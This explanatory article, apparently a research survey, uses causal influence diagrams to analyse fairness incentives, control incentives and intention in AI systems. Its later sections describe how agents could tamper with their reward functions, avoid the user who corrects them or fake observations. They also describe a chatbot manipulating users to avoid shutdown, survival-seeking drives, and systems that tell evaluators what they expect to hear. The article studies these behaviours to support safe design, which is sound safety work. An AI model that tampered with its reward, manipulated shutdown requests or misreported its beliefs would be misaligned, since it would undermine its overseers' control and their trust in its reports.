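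It is not enough in their second example, where a model predicts success in a final music test from an earlier test. Equal numbers of men and women have high and low musical aptitude. In the final test, 95 per cent of people with high aptitude and 5 per cent of those with low aptitude pass, regardless of gender. The earlier test is biased against women. All men with high aptitude pass it, but only 90 per cent of women with high aptitude do. Among people with low aptitude, 5 per cent of each gender pass.

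A predictor without access to gender minimises squared error by predicting a probability of 0.905 for those who passed the earlier test and about 0.095 for those who failed. Because 52.5 per cent of men and 47.5 per cent of women passed the earlier test, its predictions are on average 0.04 higher for men, although men and women do equally well in the final test. The predictor cannot distinguish failures due to low aptitude from failures due to the bias against women.

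If the predictor also receives gender, it can use the earlier test result correctly for both men and women. For those who failed, the prediction is now 0.05 for men and 0.14 for women, and for those who passed it is 0.907 for men and 0.903 for women. The average prediction is 0.5 for both genders, and the introduced variation is zero. Ashurst and colleagues show that this remedy works for any diagram if the loss is P-admissible. A predictor that omits the sensitive attribute may therefore be less fair, by this measure, than one that uses it.

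They acknowledge that the remedy has limits. Women who passed the earlier test now receive a slightly lower prediction, which they may consider unfair. If the organisation turns the predictions into decisions by accepting everyone above 0.5, it again passes or fails people outright. In the music example, the gap is then 0.05 whether or not the model receives gender. Accepting each person with a probability equal to their prediction would preserve equal averages, but people with identical records could then receive different decisions.

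The remedy also conflicts with counterfactual fairness. When the predictor doesn't use gender, changing a person's gender changes their prediction only if it changes their earlier test result, which happens for at least 5 per cent of people. When gender is an input, no woman gets the same prediction as any man, so changing anyone's gender would change their prediction. Most of these changes might be small, but the averages are equal only because the predictor treats men and women differently.

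#### How common the problem is

Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six variables to find out how often a flagged diagram leads to introduced unfairness. When the loss counted wrong predictions, introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20 per cent of the 1,000 models that met the general condition. Under a P-admissible loss, it exceeded 0.01 in 16 per cent of the 1,000 models that met the stricter condition. The results changed little with the number of variables or the density of arrows. Random models may not resemble real hiring or admissions data, so these percentages are not estimates of how many real systems are affected.

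A stricter standard, called separation, requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same label. If labels are 0 or 1 and predictions lie between these values, separation rules out introduced total variation. A group's average prediction then depends only on the share of its members whose label is 1, so the gap in average predictions between groups is no larger than the gap in average labels. But predictions can violate separation even when there is no introduced total variation. In the hiring example with squared error, the gap does not grow, but men who pass the test still receive higher predictions on average than women who pass.

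### Other definitions and stand-ins

Everitt and colleagues point out that the same method works for any definition of fairness. An objective rewards a kind of unfairness if every optimal policy has it, so whether an objective rewards unfairness depends on the definition. For the grade predictor, squared error leaves only one optimal prediction for each set of inputs, which makes the results under different definitions easy to compare.

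| Inputs besides gender | Average prediction, groups 1 and 2 | Introduced total variation | Counterfactually fair to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 78 and 73 | 0 | No |
| None | 75.5 and 75.5 | −5 | Yes |
| Names that reveal race | 78 and 73 | 0 | No |

Introduced total variation doesn't distinguish between a predictor that uses the school and one that uses race itself, inferred from names, because both reproduce the existing five-point gap. Both are unfair under counterfactual fairness, but Carey and colleagues report the criticism that this criterion is too strict, since an attribute may affect a decision through a factor that is reasonable to use. Path-specific fairness addresses this by ruling out only the effects that occur along unfair causal paths.

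Carey and colleagues also discuss a test that does not require anyone to label the routes. It counts unfairness as incentivised only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The grade predictor would pass this test when it uses the school, because race then adds no information. But a predictor trained on biased records can also pass. In one of their examples, race affects where people live, and where they live affects how many of their accidents are recorded but not how many they have. Once the address is known, race adds no information about the records, so the test finds no incentive for unfairness. The predictor will still assign higher risk to people who live where more accidents are recorded.

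An input can also stand in for a sensitive attribute without widening the overall gap. In an example from Ashurst and colleagues, human reviewers give degrees in mathematics and statistics the same score of 5, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80 per cent of the mathematicians, and women 80 per cent of the statisticians. A model given only the degree learns to predict 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians.

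The gap between men and women is 2 in the reviewers' scores and 0.72 in the predictions, so introduced total variation is −1.28. By that measure, the model reduces unfairness. But it also penalises statistics degrees because many women hold them, which the reviewers did not do, so men with these degrees lose points too. Ashurst and colleagues detect this by comparing the effect of gender through the degree in the predictions, which is 0.72, with the same effect in the labels, which is zero.

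They suggest that this kind of amplification is evidence that an input is a harmful stand-in, or proxy. An earlier definition of proxy discrimination required someone to decide in advance which variables were proxies. However, measuring amplification requires knowing the causal diagram and sometimes the exact functions. It also does not settle whether an employer may use a variable that carries an effect of gender without amplifying it. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as its proxy.

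### Race and gender as causes

Counterfactual fairness and the response incentive both assume that an intervention on race or gender has a clear meaning. Critics from law, philosophy and the social sciences dispute this. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, argued that the counterfactual causal model is the wrong way to detect discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann later directed this criticism at causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020).

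The main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. In the standard causal analysis, sex affects admission directly and also through the choice of department, and only the direct effect counts as intentional discrimination. Separating the two effects requires assuming modularity, which means that each arrow in the causal diagram represents a distinct mechanism that could change without altering the others.

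Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex does not fit this assumption. In their view, many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society, not results of a separate trait that comes first. In the grade example, if unequal access to schools is part of what makes the two groups racial groups, the arrow from race to school does not connect a cause with a distinct effect. Changing an applicant's race while leaving the rest of the model unchanged would then have no clear meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with diagrams of the features that constitute a social group, and then debating which ways of acting on those features are wrong.

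Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a further problem about what a counterfactual should hold fixed. They imagine Nora, a woman whose loan application fails, and consider the claim that she would have received the loan had she not been Latina. Whether this is true depends on which alternative version of Nora is relevant, and people who judge similarity differently can reach contradictory answers. They conclude that counterfactuals about social categories often rest on an incoherent idea of what those categories are. They do not reject counterfactuals altogether, but they want anyone who uses them to state the choices and value judgements involved.

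Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for several more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, researchers can randomise the names on job applications to change the race that an employer perceives. The same four researchers argue in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that causal models make explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. They warn that a fairness rule can have misleading and undesirable results if it ignores the real causal relationships.

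Randomising the names that employers see is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that race or sex is separate from its supposed effects, and a randomised name doesn't test that. It shows how an employer reacts to a name, whereas the grade predictor responds to race through years of schooling. A designer could follow Kusner and colleagues' suggestion and replace race in the diagram with more specific variables, such as family wealth or school district boundaries. Response incentives on those variables would have a clearer meaning, but the designer would still have to decide which of them count as part of race, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to settle first.

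Introduced total variation is less affected by the dispute because it compares group averages and requires no intervention on race or gender. Someone must still assign people to groups, which Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge is difficult practically and ethically.

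## What a decision is used to influence

The grade predictor raises concern about what its decisions respond to, whereas the recommender raises concern about the effects of its decisions, because the posts it shows can change a user's opinions. A designer may want to know whether the recommender would gain from more control over opinions, whether it gains from the control it already has, or whether opinions will change at all. These questions can have different answers even in a very small model.

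The following click rates are an invented illustration. A neutral post leaves the user calm, and a polarising post agitates them.

| Probability of a click | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Polarising post | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The recommender can bring about only two of these four combinations. A neutral post reaches a calm user and gets a click rate of 0.50, while a polarising post makes the user agitated and gets 0.80. The only optimal policy is to show the polarising post. Calm users prefer neutral posts, so the polarising post does better only because it makes users agitated.

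### Value of control

Value of control is the amount a system would gain if it could set a variable as well as make its decision. Ross Shachter introduced the concept in 1986. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, control of a variable $X$ is valuable in a model $\mathcal{M}$ if

$$\max_{g} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_g) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}).$$

The right side is the best the system can do by choosing only its decision. On the left, the system also chooses a new function $g$ for the variable. This function may use the same causes and random term as the old one, and $\mathcal{M}_g$ is the model with $g$ in place.

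In the illustration, the user's opinion has no value of control. A recommender that could set the post and the opinion separately could reach any entry in the table, but it already gets the highest, 0.80, because the post it chooses brings about the opinion it would have set.

Control becomes valuable if the recommender's influence is incomplete. Suppose that a fifth of users hold settled opinions and stay calm whatever they see, and that the recommender cannot identify them. Polarising posts are still the best choice, but their average click rate falls to 0.72. Full control over users' opinions would raise it back to 0.80, so that control is worth 0.08. No post can change what a user thought before seeing it, but control over those original opinions would also be worth 0.08, because the recommender could make sure that none of them were settled.

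A diagram with one decision admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction, the diagram without the nonrequisite information links, has a directed path from $X$ to a utility. Everitt and colleagues knew of no earlier criterion more specific than the requirement that $X$ be a direct or indirect cause of utility. In the grade predictor, gender meets that earlier requirement because it can affect the prediction and, through it, accuracy. Gender does not meet the new criterion, because its information link is nonrequisite. In the recommender's diagram, every information link is requisite and every variable has a directed path to clicks, so all the variables meet the criterion, including the original opinions and the system's model of them.

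Like the proof for the response incentive, the soundness proof relies on an optimal policy that ignores all nonrequisite observations. Such a policy still exists after $X$ receives a new function. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to utility, the new function does not change the observations this policy uses or affect its utility by any other route. The policy would do equally well with the old function, so controlling $X$ does not increase the maximum achievable utility.

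The completeness proof constructs a model for each kind of path. If the path avoids the decision, $X$ is normally 0 and each later variable on the path copies the one before it, so setting $X$ to 1 raises utility by 1. If the path goes through the decision, the proof reuses the coin game. $X$ is normally 0, which erases an observation that the system needs to guess the coin. Setting $X$ to 1 restores the observation and raises the average utility from 0 to 1. Value of control can therefore come from better information. In the lawn-watering example, Everitt and colleagues note that Mr Jones might value control over the weather forecast because he could make it more accurate.

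### Two copies of one decision

Value of control does not show whether a system gains from the influence it already has. To test for that, Everitt and colleagues imagine an environment with two copies of the decision. One copy affects the environment only through the variable of interest, and the other has all of the decision's other effects. If changing the first copy changes utility, the variable has an instrumental control incentive.

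For the recommender, the first copy determines the user's opinion and the second determines the post on the screen. A real recommender must give both copies the same value, but the thought experiment lets them differ. When both are set to the polarising post, the click rate is 0.80. If only the first copy is switched to the neutral post, the user is as calm as after seeing a neutral post but still sees the polarising one. The click rate falls to 0.40, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

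This calculation is the nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$, where $d$ is the neutral post. In general, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$, given the observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq 0.$$

The left side is what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, and in the illustration it is 0.40. The polarising post beats the neutral post by only 0.30, because it gains 0.40 through opinion and loses 0.10 through its direct effect on clicks.

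The definition requires only that influence through the variable would make a difference, even if the optimal policy does not exploit it. Suppose that agitated users clicked on polarising posts with probability 0.45 instead of 0.80. The neutral post would then be optimal, with a click rate of 0.50, and users would stay calm. An instrumental control incentive on opinion would still exist, because the neutral post's click rate would rise to 0.55 if the user were agitated. The recommender does not pursue this gain because the only post that agitates users gets fewer clicks overall.

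A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, the decision cannot change $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility, changing $X$ cannot change utility. In both cases the decision has no indirect effect on utility through $X$, so the graphical criterion is sound. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues let the decision be 0 or 1 and have each later variable on the path, including utility, copy the one before it. The optimal decision is then 1. If $X$ took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, utility would fall from 1 to 0.

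In the recommender's diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks meet this condition. The original opinions do not, because no path leads from the posts to them. Any variable that meets the condition also meets the one for value of control, because the part of the path after the variable cannot return to the decision without forming a cycle, and so contains no information link that the minimal reduction could remove. In a particular model, however, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive but no value of control, as opinion does with the original click rates.

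In 2008 Steve Omohundro hypothesised that advanced AI systems would seek to survive and acquire computing power because both help with many goals. Carey interprets these tendencies as undesired instrumental control incentives. The same analysis applies to a system that can interfere with its own reward.

### Means and side effects

Suppose now that polarising posts have a click rate of 0.80 and neutral posts 0.50, whatever the user's mood. The recommender still shows polarising posts, and users still become agitated. But the click rate would be the same if they stayed calm, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, and the agitation is now a side effect.

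Carey defines the impact incentive to cover influence of both kinds. The definition needs a baseline policy $\pi'$ for comparison, a function $\delta$ that measures the distance between two values of a variable, and a threshold $c$. There is an incentive to impact $W$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi$, some setting $\varepsilon$ of the random terms gives

$$\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > c,$$

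where $W^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ is the value of $W$ under policy $\pi$. For the recommender, the baseline could be to show only neutral posts, and the distance could be 1 if the user's mood differs and 0 if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.5, there is an impact incentive on opinion whether agitation is a means to clicks or a side effect.

The result depends on the baseline. Compared with a policy of always showing polarising posts, the optimal policy has no impact on opinion. A designer therefore has to decide what an acceptable recommender would do before using the concept to criticise an actual one. An instrumental control incentive can also exist without an impact incentive. This happens in the variant where the neutral post is optimal, because users stay as calm as they would under the neutral baseline.

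A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if both the variable and some utility are downstream of the decision. If the variable is not downstream, every policy leaves it the same. If no utility is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy need not change the variable from its baseline value. To show that an incentive is possible whenever both are downstream, Carey constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and the variable and the utility both equal the decision. Every optimal policy sets the variable to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 leaves it at 0.

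A decision can influence a variable that has no path to utility, but that influence must be a side effect. When the variable does have such a path, as opinions do in the recommender's diagram, the influence could be a means or a side effect, depending on the numerical values in the model.

Whether an effect counts as instrumental or as a side effect can also depend on which part of a system the modeller treats as the agent. Carey, who credits the example to Paul Christiano, considers Q-learning, which learns to predict the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. In one model, the whole learner is the agent and the actual reward is its utility. The action affects the later state of the environment, which affects the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. In another model, the agent is only the component that picks the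 action, and its utility is the predicted reward. The prediction depends only on the current state and the action, so the effect on the later state is a side effect. Both models describe the same physical system, so this effect may be just as finely tuned to the reward even though the second model classes it as a side effect.

### Comparison with intention

Moral judgements about people also separate the effects someone intends from those they merely foresee. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, used influence diagrams to model how observers make this distinction. The paper defines an intention as a minimal set of foreseen outcomes whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy.

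They apply it to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit one man. If the side track leads away from the five, removing the man from the diagram would not change the decision, so hitting him is a side effect. If the side track loops back towards the five, the trolley stops only because it hits him, so hitting him is intended, although his death is not. Everitt and colleagues describe this definition as more refined than the instrumental control incentive, but not properly formalised.

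*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) holds outcomes fixed instead of removing them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this approach. Its first approximation is that someone intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for them, provided that it also guaranteed the outcome. In its example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to receive the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

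Sometimes no single outcome explains an action. Alice donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, and she would keep her money if she received only one of these benefits. Both definitions look for a minimal set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if it also produced them. They count every outcome in this set as intended, and the set does not include the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives.

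What someone intends to influence can depend on the alternative to which the choice is compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist who values each school or clinic he supports at 1 and subtracts 1 for the overhead of running any programme. He chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, for a total of 8, over one that supports two schools and five clinics. If five schools were guaranteed, the other programme would be worth 9, so compared with that programme, he intends to support only schools. If the alternative is to do nothing, guaranteeing just the schools or just the clinics would not bring its value up to 8, so he intends to support both.

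#### Adding and subtracting influence

Carey calls this kind of intention additive, because the test adds an outcome to an alternative policy. He also defines a subtractive kind, which takes an outcome away from the optimal policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy, $\pi'$ a worse alternative and $\mathbf{Z}$ a minimal set of variables that passes the test. The two tests are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}] \quad \text{(additive)},$$

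$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}] \quad \text{(subtractive)}.$$

With the original click rates, the additive and subtractive tests give different answers for the user's opinion. If the user were sure to be agitated, a neutral post would have a click rate of 0.55, still below the polarising post's 0.80, so opinion fails the additive test. Adding clicks to the set does not help, because fixing clicks alone would be enough and the larger set would not be minimal. If the polarising post left the user calm, its click rate would be 0.40, below the neutral post's 0.50, so opinion passes the subtractive test. Opinion fails the additive test because agitation adds little unless the post is also polarising. That result is hard to accept as an account of manipulation, because the polarising post gets more clicks than the neutral post only by agitating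 users.

An instrumental control incentive can exist without either kind of intention. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but leads to good grades, which add 10, and the grades lead to a job, which adds another 10. Her total is therefore 19 if she studies and 0 if she doesn't. If she studied but the job turned out as it would have without studying, she would get 9 instead of 19, so the job has an instrumental control incentive.

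The job fails both tests of intention. If the student were sure to get it without studying, she would have only 10, which is less than 19. If she studied and lost only the job, she would still have 9, which is better than nothing. Grades alone pass both tests because the job follows from them, so no minimal set includes the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this result unintuitive and avoid it by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which separates the value of good grades from their role in getting the job. Under their definition, the student then also intends to get the job. They acknowledge that intention depends on the choice of variables. Both models have an instrumental control incentive on the job.

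An instrumental control incentive is also broader than intention because it includes influences that reduce utility. If Bob had to compensate Alice, he would be better off if the fire spared her car. The car would then have an instrumental control incentive, although Bob still would not intend to destroy it. This breadth helps when searching for possible problems, but the incentive alone does not establish that a system benefits from its influence.

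#### Beliefs and policies

Intention depends on what an agent believes, while the analysis of incentives usually starts from the real environment. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Ward and colleagues also tie intentions to particular circumstances. If a spy sends a signal to lure a submarine into a minefield, but the signal is lost and the submarine enters by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that outcome.

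An incentive must be present under every optimal policy, whereas intention concerns the policy an agent actually follows. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can maximise watch time equally well by matching users' tastes or showing addictive content. The objective gives no incentive to show addictive content, because matching tastes is also optimal. A system trained on this objective might still learn to show it, and only examining the system's own policy would reveal this.

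Ward and colleagues criticise the 2018 definition because it allows an agent to intend outcomes that it does not believe it can influence, which their own definition rules out. They prove that a diagram allows intention under the same condition as an instrumental control incentive, which is that a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility. Carey extends the result to subtractive intention. The definitions can therefore give different results for a particular model, but the diagram alone always rules out the same variables under each definition.

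## Reward tampering, shutdown and honest reporting

Designers often want a causal path from a decision through some variable to utility. A cleaning robot, for example, has to change the state of a room to earn its reward. This kind of path becomes a safety problem when the variable is part of the process that measures success, or is an instruction from the person in charge.

### Changing the reward instead of doing the task

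Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn as much total reward as possible. The reward usually comes from a computer program, the reward function, which converts information from sensors into a number. People may correct or retrain the program when it rewards the wrong things. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines what an agent can gain by interfering with this process.

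Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area. The reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The intended values of the two parameters are $1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks, but the program starts with them swapped. Each parameter has its own tile on the grid and changes sign when the agent steps on that tile. If the agent visits the user's tile, both parameters return to their intended values. The agent earns the most reward by making both parameters $1$, then avoiding the user and collecting every diamond and rock. One diamond and one rock in the goal area then give a reward of 2 per time step, although their intended reward is 0.

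In the diagram, the intended path runs from the action $A_1$ through the state $S_2$, which includes the positions of the rocks and diamonds, to the reward $R_2$. Changing the reward function instead uses the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, where $\Theta$ stands for both parameters. This path bypasses the state, which is what the user cares about.

The agent can also influence the person who corrects the reward function. If it walks around the user, the correction never happens and the agent can keep earning reward for rocks. The path is now $A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$, because the correction depends on the state, which includes the agent's position. Everitt and colleagues classify this "feedback tampering" as a kind of reward function tampering. It is harder to diagnose because legitimate corrections follow the same path. An agent that walks up to the user to have a faulty function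 repaired also affects its future reward through the user.

In the third case, the reward function is unchanged but receives false information. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function see only four tiles near the agent. By visiting a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to this view, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. The best plan is to fill the view with fake diamonds and go to the goal area. The path is $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, where $O$ is the observation and $\Theta^O$ is the relationship between the observation and the real positions. The agent has less reason to tamper if it needs the same camera to find its way. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can blind that camera without losing its own view.

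Some of these possibilities also exist outside gridworlds. In one version of Super Mario, a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, rats were given a button that stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through an electrode, and they pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat. Some researchers suspect that social media algorithms influence users' moods to get more likes. Everitt and colleagues would count that as tampering too if the intended task was to supply useful content.

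The diagnosis depends on how the designer labels the diagram. A tile on the grid is not inherently part of a reward function, so the designer has to decide which parts of the world belong to the reward process and which influences on them are acceptable. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this is normal use. A robot that holds a picture in front of the camera changes the relationship between the image and the features that matter for the task, even though the camera itself is unaltered. The definition also excludes agents that exploit a badly chosen reward without interfering with it, such as the Coast Runners agent, which kept collecting power-ups but left the scoring system alone.

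As with other instrumental control incentives, a path shows only that the agent could benefit from tampering. If the reward function already gave every state the maximum reward, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

### Following a shutdown command

Designers who find a fault in a system's objective may need to stop the system. Carey notes that controllability presumably means that instructions causally affect what the system does. A response incentive on the shutdown command is therefore desirable, but it does not ensure that the system obeys.

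Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a highly capable chatbot. Half of its users value the conversation ($L = 1$) and half would rather stop ($L = 0$). The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user ($M = 1$) or not ($M = 0$). The user then asks it to continue ($H = 1$) or to shut down ($H = 0$). Without manipulation, the request matches the user's wishes, and with manipulation it is the opposite. Finally, the chatbot decides whether to continue ($S = 1$) or shut down ($S = 0$). The user's utility is

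$$U = S(2L - 1),$$

which is $1$ if a welcome conversation continues, $-1$ if an unwelcome one continues, and $0$ after a shutdown. Four simple policies give the following results.

| Policy | Obeys requests | User asks for shutdown when needed | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the user, then obey | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, then obey | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| Respect the user, then do the opposite | No | Yes | −1/2 |
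| Manipulate, then do the opposite | No | Yes | 1/2 |

Under all four policies, the final decision changes with the request. If the chatbot's objective were the user's utility, the highest possible average would be 1/2, which the first and last policies both reach. The chatbot cannot observe the user's wishes directly, so every optimal policy must use the request. There is therefore a response incentive on the request, even though one of the optimal policies does the opposite of whatever the user asks.

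#### Conditions for safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt define a general shutdown problem by the path

$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U,$$

in which each dashed arrow may pass through other variables. $D_1$ is the system's behaviour before the request, and $D_2$ is its decision about whether to obey. Shutdown, $S$, is a separate variable because a system may try to obey and fail, for instance if it has already created other programs that keep running. Unlike the earlier off-switch game, the definition does not require the human to be even approximately rational.

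A policy $\pi$ is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. The first is obedience:

$$P^\pi(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1.$$

The intervention means that the system must obey a request even in circumstances where the human would not normally make one. The second condition is that the human is always vigilant, which means that for any information $\mathbf{pa}^H$ available to the human,

$$H = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} - U \mid \mathbf{pa}^H] > 0.$$

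This means the human requests shutdown whenever it would be better than letting the system proceed, but may also request it more often than necessary. The third condition, caution, requires that shutting the system down would not leave the human worse off in expectation than a neutral level of zero, $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, and an obedient system complies. Expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give at least zero. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by becoming indispensable. If it ran an electricity network that would fail without it, a vigilant human might never ask it to stop.

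In the chatbot example, shutdown always gives a utility of zero, so all four policies are cautious. Respecting the user and then obeying also meets the other two conditions, obedience and vigilance. Manipulating the user and then obeying fails on vigilance, because users who would rather stop ask the chatbot to continue. Since the chatbot always obeys, the outcome is worse than if it shut down every time.

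Manipulating the user and then doing the opposite does the user no harm in this example, because the chatbot can work out the user's wishes from the distorted request. But the user is not in control. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, average utility would fall to −1, whereas shutting down would still give zero. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy has both obedience and vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutdown after any change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact.

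Causal theories of incentives also show when a system cannot help people by guessing what they want. A cautious system may control its own shutdown, sometimes stay on, and remain uncertain whether the human would want it to shut down. Such a system can be sure of shutting down when necessary only if it keeps the human vigilant and follows the requests it receives.

#### Why obedience can encourage manipulation

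The chatbot in Carey and Everitt's example is trained to maximise conversation time, not the user's utility. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose that half of all users ask to stop, but an emotional appeal would persuade half of those users to stay. If the chatbot always obeys requests to stop, the appeal raises the share of conversations that continue from 50 to 75 per cent. If the chatbot can ignore these requests, it can continue every conversation without the appeal.

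The system therefore has a motive to influence the command because it obeys the command, as its designers wanted. Its first decision affects reward through the path $D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S$, and obedience makes the middle of that path effective. A system that ignored the command would lose this motive, but its designers would lose control of it. A physical off-switch creates the same motive even in a disobedient system, because the command then causes the shutdown directly. Several proposed objectives try to keep the system obedient without rewarding it for influencing the command.

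Carey and Everitt's conditions do not rule out some kinds of manipulation. A system that cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power could still meet all three, because a vigilant human would prefer it to continue. The conditions are also hard to apply. Vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, but designers who could specify that utility exactly could train the system to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown command. Obedience does not depend on anyone's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown that covers any work the system has passed to other programs.

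### Training a system to report what it believes

Vigilance depends on what people know, and a capable system may know much more than its supervisors. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem as a causal influence diagram and proves a limit on what training can guarantee.

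In the first example, an AI weather reporter receives a question and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its decision is the answer it gives. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the reporter nor its developers observe it directly. The developers can reward correct answers about temperature by comparing them with the measurements, but they cannot do this for sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

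A variable is latent for someone if they do not observe it directly. The problem concerns variables that are latent for the person asking the question, even if the system observes them. The system may also have the same data as the person but draw better conclusions from it. For example, a drone and its operator may both receive a stream of laser measurements, but only the drone can turn them into the shapes and distances of objects.

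#### Truth and honesty

Friedl and colleagues use two causal models, one of the real environment, $\mathcal{M}^*$, and one of the system's beliefs about it, $\mathcal{M}^A$. An answer $D = y$ about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if, given what the system observes, no other value $\hat{y}$ is more probable according to its own model:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \geq \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D).$$

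A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will sometimes be honest but wrong. A referee with perfect linesmen will also be honest but wrong if he overrules a correct report because he believes they have taken bribes.

The first referee errs for lack of information, and the second because of a false model of the world. A sufficiently capable system with enough information to settle the answer makes neither error, and its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The proof uses Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that a system able to adapt almost optimally to changes in its environment must have learned a close approximation of the environment's causal structure. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to train honesty, as long as somebody can tell which answers are true.

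#### What the theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues then add an evaluator, $E$, to the diagram. The system receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. In their example, a human engineer judges whether pieces of code are correct, and a system learns to predict correctness from the engineer's labels. The result could be an honest system or an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the engineer would consider correct.

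If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that is optimal for the training reward becomes an evaluation simulator. Suppose the engineer regularly approves faulty code when it contains reassuring comments. A system that learns this pattern gets more reward by approving such code, even if it recognises the fault. This is an incentive in the usual sense, because every optimal policy gives the wrong answer. In the fairness case, the insurer's predictor that learned from biased accident records had the same problem. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the system cannot predict when to copy them.

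The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 training examples correctly but would approve 30 of 100 harder examples that contain hidden faults. An honest system and an evaluation simulator both get full marks in training. On the harder examples, the simulator approves the same 30 faulty pieces of code as the engineer would, while an honest system that recognises the faults rejects them.

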